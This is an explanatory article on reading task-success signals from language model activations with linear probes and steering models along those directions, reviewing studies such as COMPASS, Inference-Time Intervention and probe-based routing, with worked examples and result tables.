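# Steering Language Models Along Directions That Predict Task Success

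## Probes, steering and the question in dispute

A language model is a computer program that continues a given text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the model computes a very large number of intermediate values. Researchers can record these values, study them, and change them while the model runs.

Some of the values carry information about whether the model will succeed at its task. A simple classifier, fitted to problems the model has already attempted, can often predict whether the model will solve the next one. The classifier also gives a direction, which is how the values tend to differ between problems the model solves and problems it fails. An experiment can then test whether shifting the values toward success makes the model solve a problem it would otherwise fail.

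Research groups ran versions of this experiment in 2025 and 2026 and got results that are hard to reconcile. One study found large gains, another got null results, and steering sometimes made performance worse. The researchers also disagree about what a gain or a null result would show about how a model represents its own competence. Their models range from 3 million to 24 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

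### Activations

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes vectors (lists of numbers) for each token, called activations. The central one is the residual stream, a running vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. Llama-3.1-8B, a model used in several of these experiments whose parameters anyone can download, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) compare studying the residual stream to inspecting a program's intermediate memory.

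Two kinds of unit add to the stream. Attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each layer, copy information from earlier tokens into the vector for the current one. A further block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms what that vector already contains. Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, write the sum in this form:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Σₕ Wₕaₕ + mₗ

Here xₗ is the residual stream as it enters layer l, aₕ is the output of head h, Wₕ is a fixed matrix that maps this output into the stream, and mₗ is the output of the MLP. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a probability for every possible next token. Since the heads and the MLP add their outputs to the stream, an experimenter can add a vector too, and the later layers will compute with the altered stream.

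### Finding a direction and pushing along it

Dutta and colleagues use 7,473 problems with known answers for fitting, taken from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They run the model once on each problem with a direct-answer prompt, which tells it to give the answer without written working. They store the output of every attention head at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Then they grade the answer and label the stored activations 1 for a success or 0 for a failure.

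There are two common ways to get a direction out of the labelled activations. The simpler is subtraction: average the activations on successes, average those on failures, and take the difference. This is the difference-of-means direction,

v = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two averages. The alternative is to train a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of success:

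P(success) ≈ σ(w·h + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, b is a constant, and the list of weights w is a direction. The two methods can yield different directions, even on the same data. Researchers call these directions correctness directions or solvability beliefs, and "success direction" covers both.

Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model runs:

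h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength and sign of the push. At zero the model runs as usual, a positive value moves the activation toward the successes, and a negative value moves it toward the failures. A large α can lower the quality of the output, and Wehner and colleagues describe methods that shrink the activation back to its normal size after the addition to avoid this. Dutta and colleagues rescale v so that α counts standard deviations, a measure of how widely a head's activations usually vary along the direction. In one of their settings for Llama-3.1-8B, α is 15.66, which moves the head's activation far outside its normal range along that direction. The experimenter must also choose where to add the vector. Dutta and colleagues steer eight selected heads, whereas Sanyal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence is Not Competence*, add their vector to the residual stream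 at the last token of the prompt.

One problem from Dutta and colleagues' paper shows the whole procedure. Mary has 30 sheep. Half give 1 kg of milk a day and the other half give 2 kg. How much milk does she collect every day? The correct answer is 45 kg, but Llama-3.1-8B wrote 15 kg when given the direct-answer prompt.

If this problem is in the set used for fitting, it contributes one stored vector per head and the label 0. A head's real output is a long vector, but this example uses just two invented numbers. Suppose a head's output averages (0.6, 0.2) on successes and (0.2, 0.5) on failures. The difference is (0.4, −0.3), and scaling it to length 1 gives v = (0.8, −0.6). Now suppose the sheep problem is a new problem instead, with the activation (0.1, 0.4). Multiplying the activation by v number by number and adding the results gives a score of −0.16, close to the average failure score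 of −0.14. If the spread along v is 0.25 and α is 2, the push is 2 × 0.25 × (0.8, −0.6) = (0.4, −0.3). The activation becomes (0.5, 0.1) and its score rises to 0.34, close to the average success score of 0.36.

Steering changed how the model wrote its response; the number 45 appears nowhere in the steering arithmetic. The steered model opened with "To find the total milk collected", worked out 15 × 1 and 15 × 2, and added them to get 45. Written working that comes before the answer is called a chain of thought. The same model also reached 45 when the researchers explicitly asked for a chain of thought, but it used 323 tokens, compared with 108 when steered.

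### Before, during and after the answer

In the sheep example, the reading is taken at the end of the prompt. Success can also be read later, but the reading then means something different. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asks a model two questions that illustrate the difference. The first gives the model only a problem and asks for its chance of solving it. The second also includes the model's own answer and asks how likely that answer is to be right.

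A probe applied before the answer begins can only forecast the outcome, because the activation at the end of the prompt depends on the problem and the model, not on an answer. Sanyal et al. and Dutta et al. both probe activations at this point.

During the working, "success" can mean two things. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a very small model on an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target and may go back after a bad step. They recorded at each step whether the target was still reachable without going back, and separately whether the whole attempt ended in a correct answer. Take the numbers 2, 3 and 4 and the target 14. A player who starts with 2 + 3 = 5 is left with 4 and 5, and no combination of those makes 14. The player can still go back, multiply 3 by 4, add 2 and win. Just after the bad step,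 then, the target is out of reach and the final answer is nevertheless going to be correct, so a probe trained on one label learns something different from a probe trained on the other. (The example that Nwadike and colleagues print misfires. They treat 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 as a dead end for the target 425, but 10 ÷ 10 = 1, 3 − 1 = 2, 50 ÷ 2 = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425. A slip in an illustration need not mean that the labels they computed are wrong.)

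In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) read the activation at the last token of an answer, where it reflects that particular answer. They mainly use TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about popular misconceptions. They take a correct and an incorrect answer to a question, neither written by the model, attach each to the question in a separate run, and fit a probe to tell the two apart.

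A forecast cannot do this job because it gives only one reading per question. For the sheep problem, that reading is the same whether the model goes on to write 15 or 45. Even a good forecast does not determine whether a given attempt succeeds. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer each of about 10,000 medical exam questions ten times. About 31 percent of its wrong attempts were on questions it got right at least six times out of ten, for which a perfect forecast would have predicted success.

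Forecasts are also more easily confounded than readings of finished answers. With finished answers, a researcher can hold the question fixed and vary only the answer. Forecasting always involves comparing different problems, and the ones a model solves may be shorter or come from a topic it handles well. To control for this, Sanyal and colleagues kept 846 of 3,000 mathematics problems, half solved and half unsolved, with the two halves matched for topic and length.

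Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, express the contrast in terms of probability. Suppose a model given the sheep problem many times answers 15 kg in 80 percent of runs and 45 kg in the rest. Under their hypothesis, the activation before the answer reflects how concentrated the answers are, which they measure by squaring the shares and adding them (0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68). The activation after an answer would reflect that answer's share relative to the other answers, so 15 kg would score higher than 45 kg. Both quantities are often higher when the model is right, but in this invented example the more common answer, 15 kg, is wrong.

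Steering can only affect an answer that the model has not yet written. Anyone who fits a direction on finished answers and then adds it at an earlier point assumes that it means the same thing at both points.

### Three claims about a success direction

It is easy to slide between three claims here:

- Success is decodable: a probe can read it from the activations.
- Pushing the activations along the direction changes how the task turns out.
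- The model itself uses the direction when nobody is pushing.

A direction could predict success accurately and still be useless for steering, just as warming a thermometer raises its reading without making anyone ill. Even if steering along the direction does help, it might work through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. Aspirin, for example, lowers a fever even though a lack of aspirin didn't cause it.

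Each claim rests on a different kind of evidence. Researchers usually measure decodability by a probe's AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC has an advantage over accuracy when the numbers of successes and failures are uneven. If a model solves nine problems in ten, a probe that always predicts success is right 90 percent of the time but has an AUROC of 0.5.

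Evidence that steering improves performance has to come from the model's answers, which must get better and not merely change. Nwadike and colleagues found that steering corrected some wrong answers but made some right answers wrong, with no reliable overall gain. Steering by the same amount in a random direction is a useful comparison, because any large enough disturbance will change what a model writes.

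The claim that the model uses the information is the hardest to test. Erasure removes from the activations whatever a linear classifier could use to predict the label. If the model relies on that information, its performance should drop. Another method swaps the relevant part of an activation between a success and a failure. Cho and colleagues use steering to test whether the direction has an effect, erasure to test whether it is necessary, and swapping to test how few dimensions carry the effect. With all three methods, it matters whether the researcher then measures the model's answers or only the probe's score.

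A model may use a direction even if steering along it fails to improve performance. The direction may also carry other information the model uses, so steering can harm performance as much as it helps.

### The four views

Dutta and colleagues hold that steering along the success direction improves performance if it is applied to the few attention heads that pass the signal on to the output. Sanyal and colleagues hold that performance does not depend on the signal, because their steering moved the probe's prediction from near-certain failure to near-certain success without changing accuracy. Liu argues that nobody can cleanly steer or remove the signal, because its direction largely overlaps with that of the computation that does the task. Yu and colleagues think the direction tracks how much probability the model puts on its answers, right or wrong, rather than competence.

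These views differ on three questions. The first is whether the direction that best predicts success is also the best direction to push. The second is whether steering adds competence or only changes how the model approaches the task. The sheep problem looks like a case of elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has, because Llama-3.1-8B could already reach 45 when it wrote out its working. The third is what pushing, erasing and swapping can each establish that a probe cannot.

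## How well success can be read from a model's activations

On all four views, success can be decoded to some degree. The idea predates the steering experiments. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models at the AI company Anthropic to estimate their own chance of answering a question correctly. They had each model answer every trivia question 30 times, then trained it, along with an added output, to predict the share of correct answers. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.62 on the word problems of GSM8K. Because they retrained the whole model, their result shows that a model can learn to forecast its success, but not that its activations already contained the forecast before training. The later studies leave the model unchanged and train only a probe.

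### Forecasts from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether a single direction is enough to predict success. For six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they computed the difference-of-means direction from the residual stream at the last token of each question.

They fitted this direction on TriviaQA, a large collection of general trivia questions, and applied it unchanged to five other sets. Three are factual: the birth years of notable people, the countries that cities belong to, and the winners of Olympic events. The fourth is simple arithmetic ("What is 5 plus 2?"), and the fifth is GSM8K. The AUROCs were as follows:

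| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Arithmetic | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
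| Ministral 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The direction often predicted success better on cities and arithmetic questions than on the trivia questions it was derived from. On GSM8K, its predictions were close to chance. Choosing the best layer after the fact raised the highest GSM8K AUROC only to 0.68.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared the direction with two ways of predicting success without reading the activations. The first was to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. The second was a classifier that uses only the question's text. A separate OpenAI model turns the text into a list of numbers (an embedding), and the classifier learns from these which questions the tested model tends to fail. Excluding GSM8K, the direction beat both methods in 22 of the 24 combinations of a model and a new dataset. In one exception, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence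 predicted its success at arithmetic with an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.84 for the direction.

On TriviaQA, a text classifier built from decision trees beat the direction for all six models, by 0.03 to 0.11 AUROC. The comparison somewhat favors the decision trees, which can fit patterns that a single direction cannot. Still, a high AUROC on familiar questions is weak evidence that a model represents its own competence, since a classifier can do as well using only the text. The transfer results are better evidence. On arithmetic, the text classifiers trained on trivia fell to between 0.34 and 0.53, while the direction stayed at 0.78 or above.

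Directions fitted on the smaller datasets worked less well. Most of them were nearly at right angles to one another, which suggests that they picked up cues specific to each dataset. The exceptions were the directions for birth years and cities, which were also closer to the one from TriviaQA. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues think TriviaQA works best because its questions are varied. A usable direction took only 160 questions to fit, and 2,560 gave one as good as the full set did.

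Some of the models occasionally replied "I don't know", despite a prompt designed to elicit an answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as failures. The activations for these questions lay even further toward the failure end than those for questions the model tried and got wrong, so the researchers suggest that the direction might also be a confidence direction. Of the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, Charles Darwin's and Albert Einstein's had some of the highest scores, and the actor Jim Carter's had one of the lowest. This fits the confidence interpretation, but we would see the same pattern if the direction tracked how famous a person is.

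The direction fitted on trivia fails to predict success on the word problems in GSM8K. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may check factual recall and mathematical reasoning by different internal mechanisms. That may be true, but their data do not establish it. Probes fitted on mathematics do considerably better.

### Forecasts in mathematics and code

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, fitted linear probes to activations at the end of the prompt in models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. For mathematics, they defined success either as the model's most likely answer being right or as the most common of five answers being right. For code, they defined it as at least one of five programs passing the tests.

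*Steering Language Models Along Directions That Predict Task Success* compares each probe with two simple baselines. One uses only the number of words in the prompt. The other, TF-IDF, uses only which words occur and gives more weight to rare ones. For single answers by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.84 over three mathematics datasets, compared with 0.64 for TF-IDF and 0.61 for prompt length. The probe's lead was much smaller in code. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B reached 0.91 and TF-IDF reached 0.86. For a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained to reason at length, TF-IDF scored slightly higher than the probe, at 0.83 against 0.81.

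In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 444 LiveCodeBench tasks. The model passed 40 percent of them at the first attempt, and a probe on its activations at the last prompt token predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.88, similar to the figure above. He did not test a baseline that uses only the words of the task, so it's hard to say how much of the probe's accuracy came from recognising kinds of problem.

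Predicting success from activations may get harder as models reason for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI with low, medium and high reasoning settings. Between low and high, the average AUROC on mathematics fell from 0.78 to 0.64, even though the model solved more problems. Much of that fall comes from 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The model got only two of them wrong at the high setting, which is too few for a reliable AUROC. On nearly 3,000 problems from another competition, the AMC, the AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but it did not fall on the 5,000 test problems of MATH, a broader collection of competition problems (0.85 at low, 0.86 at high). One plausible reason for the decline is that a longer solution leaves more to be decided after the probe reads the activations.

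### Readings while the model works

Reasoning models write long workings in which they reach an answer, check it, and often try again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split these workings at phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", so that each piece contained one intermediate answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted and graded each answer. They then trained a small classifier to predict whether the answer was correct from the last-layer activation at the end of the piece. The classifier could be non-linear, but their search over settings often selected a linear probe.

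The tests covered six reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.84 on MATH, but only 0.67 on a set of logic puzzles. The probabilities were also well calibrated, so roughly 80 percent of the answers given an 80 percent chance of being right were right. On MATH, the predicted and actual rates differed by an average of 3 percentage points.

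Zhang and colleagues also read the activations earlier, before the intermediate answer appears. A tenth of the way through a piece, the classifier's accuracy was 14 points below its peak of 79 percent, and halfway through it was still 10 points below. These accuracies are hard to interpret because a classifier that approved every answer would score about 77 percent, the share of this model's intermediate answers on MATH that were right. The AUROC, which does not have this problem, also rose closer to the answer.

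In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that success also became easier to predict toward the end of an ordinary model's solutions. They prompted the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B to number its steps on GSM8K, and recorded activations just before each step and just before the marker that introduces the final answer. They could predict success from the first two steps with an AUROC of about 0.63. When they used the activation before the answer marker and its change since the last step, the AUROC averaged 0.83 across layers and reached 0.87 at the best layer.

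They also tested simpler signals. The number of steps alone scored 0.65, and features of the model's next-token probabilities, such as how spread out they are, scored 0.77. The activations scored 0.85 when averaged over three runs, so they add information, though a good part of the signal is visible in the output probabilities. Similarly, *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that the sequence of token confidences over a whole reasoning trace helps to separate correct traces from incorrect ones without using any activations.

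The late readings are not directly comparable to the forecasts above, because by the time Llama reaches the answer marker it has usually done the calculation, and the probe is in effect classifying a result already in the text. The early reading of 0.63 is a closer comparison, and it is much weaker.

### What can make a probe look better than it is

A probe will use anything that goes along with success in its training data. Prompt length is the simplest case, since longer problems tend to be harder. Di Cicco removed it as follows. For each of the 2,560 numbers in the activation, he fitted a straight line that predicts the number from the prompt length n, and subtracted the prediction:

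h′ᵢ = hᵢ − (aᵢ + bᵢn)

Here hᵢ is the i-th number in the activation, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the constants of its line. A probe trained on the remainders h′ had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.88 before the subtraction and 0.66 for length alone. The subtraction removes only linear effects of length, but that hardly matters here, because more flexible classifiers predicted success from prompt length no better than a linear one did. While the model is working on a solution, the solution's length raises the same concern. Sun and colleagues resampled their data to balance solution length, and the AUROC stayed at about 0.85.

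Topic is harder to control for. A model may be good at algebra and bad at geometry, and a probe that can tell the two apart will predict success without any other information about the problem. A baseline that uses only the text shows how much of a probe's accuracy topic could explain, so the probes' narrow margins over that baseline on LiveCodeBench matter. Matching the solved and unsolved problems, as Sanyal and colleagues did, is a stricter control. An even stricter one is possible with finished answers. One method in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) uses the difference between the activations for a passing and a failing program written for the same problem, which cancels out most of the information about the problem itself.

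Even with topic controlled for, a probe might be detecting how hard a question is for anyone, rather than for the model in particular. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of the two got right. If the forecasts reflected only general difficulty, the two models should have given similar estimates. The model that got the questions right gave higher estimates, but only by 5 to 7 percentage points on average. Lugoloobi and colleagues used the AMC problems, which have difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes predicted these human ratings better than they predicted the model's own success rate (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 against 0.40 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match in ordering). Yet probes trained on the model's results predicted its failures better than the human ratings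 did. The signal therefore seems to contain some information specific to the model, along with a great deal that is not.

The answer format also matters. A model can get a multiple-choice question right by luck, which makes the labels less reliable, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used only open-ended questions. Sun and colleagues' probe scored 0.87 on GSM8K when the model numbered its steps, but only 0.60 when the model answered in free form. Some of the drop may come from the difficulty of finding comparable places to read activations in free-form text, but a probe that depends on numbered steps is unlikely to capture a general sense of competence. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) similarly describes a correctness signal that is strong while the model works through a problem but entangled with the pattern of reasoning it follows.

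Memorised test items are another problem. If a problem and its solution were in a model's training data, the model will probably solve it, and a probe could succeed by detecting familiarity. Lugoloobi and colleagues split the LiveCodeBench problems by each model's release date. GSM8K and MATH are older than all the models here, so they can't be split this way. The concern is different for trivia, where the task is to remember the answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues acknowledge that their signal is not independent of memorisation.

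The last two risks come from how researchers divide their data. R1-Distill-Llama-8B produced about six intermediate answers per MATH problem. If answers to the same problem appeared in both the training and test sets, the probe could score well by identifying the problem, without having learned anything about correctness. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested on problems that were not in the training set, and Di Cicco used one attempt per task. Researchers can also overstate a probe's performance by trying every layer and reporting the best test score. Di Cicco chose the layer within the training data each time, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 trivia questions for choosing it.

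### Transfer to other tasks

Testing a probe on a new dataset guards against many of these problems, because a cue peculiar to one dataset should not help on another. Results within mathematics are mixed. Zhang and colleagues lost at most 0.04 in AUROC when they moved a probe between GSM8K and MATH. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Lugoloobi and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.79 on MATH from a probe trained on GSM8K, compared with 0.85 from one trained on MATH. But for GPT-OSS-20B at its medium setting, the same transfer lowered the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.54.

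A probe's performance usually drops more on tasks that are less like its training task. The probe that Sun and colleagues trained on GSM8K fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on harder mathematics and to 0.64 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. Zhang and colleagues' GSM8K probe scored 0.56 on logic puzzles. Calibration also got worse, sometimes even when the ranking stayed nearly as good. On AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues' MATH probe had an AUROC of 0.76, close to the 0.80 of a probe trained on AIME, but its probabilities were off by 28 points on average, compared with 10 for the AIME probe.

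Training on more varied tasks helps with generalization. When Kadavath and colleagues added story completion, arithmetic and programming to the trivia, the AUROC on GSM8K, which was not among the training tasks, rose from 0.62 to 0.75. So the signals for success on different tasks may share a component that a narrow dataset fails to isolate. However, *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) cites evidence that the directions for truth in different domains are often at right angles to each other.

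If the direction that predicts success changes from task to task, a steering experiment on GSM8K tests only the GSM8K direction. Either a gain or a null result there gives little evidence about whether the model has a general representation of competence.

### Uses that need no steering

A forecast of success can be useful even if steering along its direction has no effect. Zhang and colleagues used theirs to stop reasoning models early. Their probe scores each intermediate answer, and if the score is above a threshold, the model stops reasoning and that answer counts as final. On MATH, R1-Distill-Llama-8B got 88.6 percent of the problems right without early stopping. With a threshold of 0.85, it got 88.2 percent right and wrote about 24 percent fewer tokens. With a threshold of 0.9, its accuracy was unchanged and it wrote 19 percent fewer tokens.

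Stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers also saves tokens and needs no probe, but with a similar number of tokens it reached only about 82.5 percent accuracy, against 87.4 percent for a probe with a threshold of 0.8. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode information about correctness that they do not fully use, since they keep checking answers that the probe has already rated as very likely right. The results for the different thresholds were plotted from the test problems, so a threshold chosen in advance might do slightly worse.

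Sun and colleagues used a probe's forecast to make the model work longer when it was likely to fail. Just before the final answer, they inserted a short text that prompted more working. Doing this for every problem lowered accuracy, by 30.5 percentage points when the text was "Wait, let me double check". When they intervened only on the 12 percent of problems that the probe flagged, the harm mostly disappeared, but the gains were small. The best text, a prompt for one more step, corrected 26 of the 90 flagged wrong answers and spoiled 14 right ones, for a net gain of 12 problems out of 1,319, or 0.9 percentage points.

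The largest reported savings come from routing, which means choosing a model for each question. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of five options: two models with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B at its three reasoning settings. For each question x, their router picks the option i with the highest value of

p̂ᵢ(x) − λĉᵢ

where p̂ᵢ is the predicted chance of success, ĉᵢ is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose λ is 0.2, a cheap model costs 0.1 and an expensive one costs 1. If the probes give them a 90 and a 95 percent chance, the values are 0.88 and 0.75, and the cheap model gets the question. If the cheap model's chance is only 50 percent, its value drops to 0.48 and the question goes to the expensive one.

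On MATH, the router matched the 92 percent accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at its high setting for about 70 percent less money. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, it matched that setting's 93.3 percent for 37 percent less. On MATH, GPT-OSS-20B at its medium setting offers a similar saving and nearly the same accuracy without a router. It gets 91.4 percent and costs $11.78 for the test set, 71 percent less than the $40.00 for the high setting. Using the probes, the router got 91.7 percent for $10.35, which is 0.3 points more accurate than the medium setting and about 12 percent cheaper. A simpler arrangement sent questions to Qwen2.5-Math-7B first, and to GPT-OSS-20B at medium only if the probe gave the smaller model less than a 60 percent chance of success. This matched the accuracy of the medium setting and cost 17 percent less.

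On GSM8K the router gained almost nothing. Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone scored 94.5 percent, about as high as any other option, for $0.43, while the router cost $0.47 to do equally well. How much routing can save depends on how much the models differ and how accurate the forecasts are. With perfect forecasts, routing among the same five options would have reached 95.7 percent on MATH for $6.37.

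## The view that pushing along the success direction improves performance

Steering might improve a model's performance on a task, whereas a probe's forecast can save tokens or money but leaves performance unchanged. The best evidence that steering helps comes from Dutta and colleagues, whose COMPASS method adapts an older technique for making models more truthful.

### Inference-Time Intervention

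On TruthfulQA, a probe on LLaMA-7B's activations was right about 40 percentage points more often than the model's own answers. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, took this to mean that the model had information about truth that its answers did not reflect, and they tried to close the gap by steering.

They made 5,918 question-answer pairs from the dataset, each labeled true or false. They stored the output of every attention head at the last token of each pair and trained a separate probe for each head. Many probes did no better than guessing, but the best was right 83.3 percent of the time. They picked the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and pushed each head's output 15 standard deviations toward the true answers at every token the model generated.

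A model can avoid all falsehoods by replying "I have no comment" to everything, so each model's score was the share of its answers that were true multiplied by the share that were informative. Two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 judged the answers. Steering doubled the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. It raised the score of Vicuna, another such version, from 51.5 to 74.0 percent.

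The choice of direction mattered. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5 percent without steering and 42.3 percent when pushed along the difference of means. Pushing along the probe's own weights gave only 34.8 percent, and a random direction gave 31.2 percent at the same α as the difference of means, so the gain did not come from pushing the model in just any direction. The choice of heads mattered too, since pushing all of them gave 35.4 percent.

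In one comparison, where both methods could use only 5 percent of the questions, LLaMA-7B scored 49.5 percent with example answers in the prompt and 43.5 percent with steering. It scored 51.4 percent with both.

Li, Patel and colleagues also used the same heads and directions on other questions without refitting. Accuracy rose from 35.7 to 40.2 percent on MMLU, from 46.6 to 51.3 percent on a set of real search queries, and from 89.6 to 91.1 percent on TriviaQA. These tests are easier than they sound because the model never had to write an answer. On the search queries and TriviaQA, it only had to give the right answer a higher probability than a false one written by GPT-4.

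Truthfulness differs from success at a task. A model may repeat a popular misconception even though it has enough information to avoid it, while solving a word problem takes several steps of work. *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering* (2025) was an early attempt to steer reasoning. Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich contrasted activations from problems a model solved with activations from problems it failed or, in another version, from strings of random characters. They then pushed the residual stream of Mistral-7B along the resulting direction at its middle layer.

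Accuracy rose slightly on a deductive reasoning task and on GSM8K, and a direction from the deductive task improved GSM8K accuracy by almost the same amount. But the gain on GSM8K came with a negative α. This need not mean that pushing toward failure helped, because the direction came from principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the data vary most but doesn't determine which end corresponds to success. Still, this result is hard to count as evidence for pushing toward success.

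### How COMPASS selects attention heads

Dutta and colleagues keep the push from Inference-Time Intervention but do not select attention heads by probe accuracy, because a head can carry the signal but have little influence on what the model writes.

The method starts with a direct-answer prompt, which differs by model. The Llama-3.1-8B prompt includes the instruction "Give me the answer directly." The Qwen3-4B prompt is stricter: "Do not show any working or explanation." The Gemma4-12B prompt says "Answer the following question directly" for word problems and requests only the final answer on MATH.

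"Steering Language Models Along Directions That Predict Task Success" grades the answers to GSM8K and keeps 1,600 problems for fitting the direction, half solved and half unsolved, so that an imbalance between the two groups cannot affect it. The paper does the same for MATH. It uses another 300 problems to choose the settings, and keeps the test problems out of both the fitting and the choice of settings.

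For each head h, they compute the difference-of-means direction, scaled to length 1 (vₕ), and the standard deviation of the head's activations along it (σₕ). They then score the head by its likely effect on the first token of the answer. Let p₊ be the share of correct answers that begin with each possible token, let p₋ be the same for wrong answers, and let Δp = p₊ − p₋. In the case they plot, correct answers tended to begin with "To" and wrong ones with a dollar sign. The score is

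sₕ = Δp · (U Wₕ σₕ vₕ)

The rightmost term, σₕvₕ, is a push of one standard deviation toward success. The matrix Wₕ maps this push into the residual stream. After its last layer, the model applies the matrix U to give every possible next token a logit, a number that is higher for more probable tokens. The bracket therefore estimates how the push changes each token's logit. These changes are multiplied by Δp and added up, so a head scores higher for promoting tokens that begin correct answers and lower for promoting tokens that begin wrong ones.

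An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from picking the heads with the best probes. Suppose "To" opens 50 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, and a dollar sign opens 20 percent of correct answers and 50 percent of wrong ones. Then Δp is 0.3 for "To" and −0.3 for the dollar sign. If a push on head A raises the logit of "To" by 0.04 and lowers that of the dollar sign by 0.02, the score is 0.3 × 0.04 + (−0.3) × (−0.02) = 0.018. If a push on head B raises both logits by 0.05, the score is zero, even if a probe on head B separates successes from failures well. With α at 15.66, head A alone would raise the logit of "To" relative to that of the dollar sign by 15.66 × 0.06 ≈ 0.94, which would multiply the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.6.

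The score needs no extra runs of the model, but it leaves out how later layers change the push. Dutta and colleagues therefore trust it for ranking heads within a layer, but not for comparing layers at different depths. To choose layers, they add up each layer's positive scores. The totals are close to zero for the first two thirds of the model and rise sharply in the last few layers. They consider several bands of layers, all ending at the last layer, and take the eight highest-scoring heads in each. The same α can produce a bigger push in one band than in another, so they compare bands with the total push held equal. They keep the band and α that work best on the 300 problems set aside for this.

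For Llama-3.1-8B, they report steering at layer 32, the last layer, with α = 15.66. For Qwen3-4B, they report steering at layers 35 and 36, the last two, with α = 25.53. They don't give these values for Gemma4-12B. Steering at the last layer can affect later tokens only by changing which words the model writes, so it is unclear whether COMPASS does more than change how an answer begins.

### Results on mathematics

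Dutta and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, SVAMP (one-step arithmetic word problems) and MATH-500, a sample of 500 test problems from MATH. They compared it with Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) and Fractional Reasoning, which pushes every layer along the difference between activations under a chain-of-thought prompt and those under a direct-answer prompt. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

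| Model | Benchmark | Unsteered | ITI | Fractional Reasoning | COMPASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 66.8 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 83.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SVAMP | 81.0 | 68.7 | 81.0 | 85.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 42.4 | 23.6 | 42.2 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 76.2 | 71.9 | 88.3 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | SVAMP | 81.0 | 44.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 55.2 | 30.6 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
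| Gemma4-12B | GSM8K | 49.4 | 22.3 | 65.4 | 88.0 |
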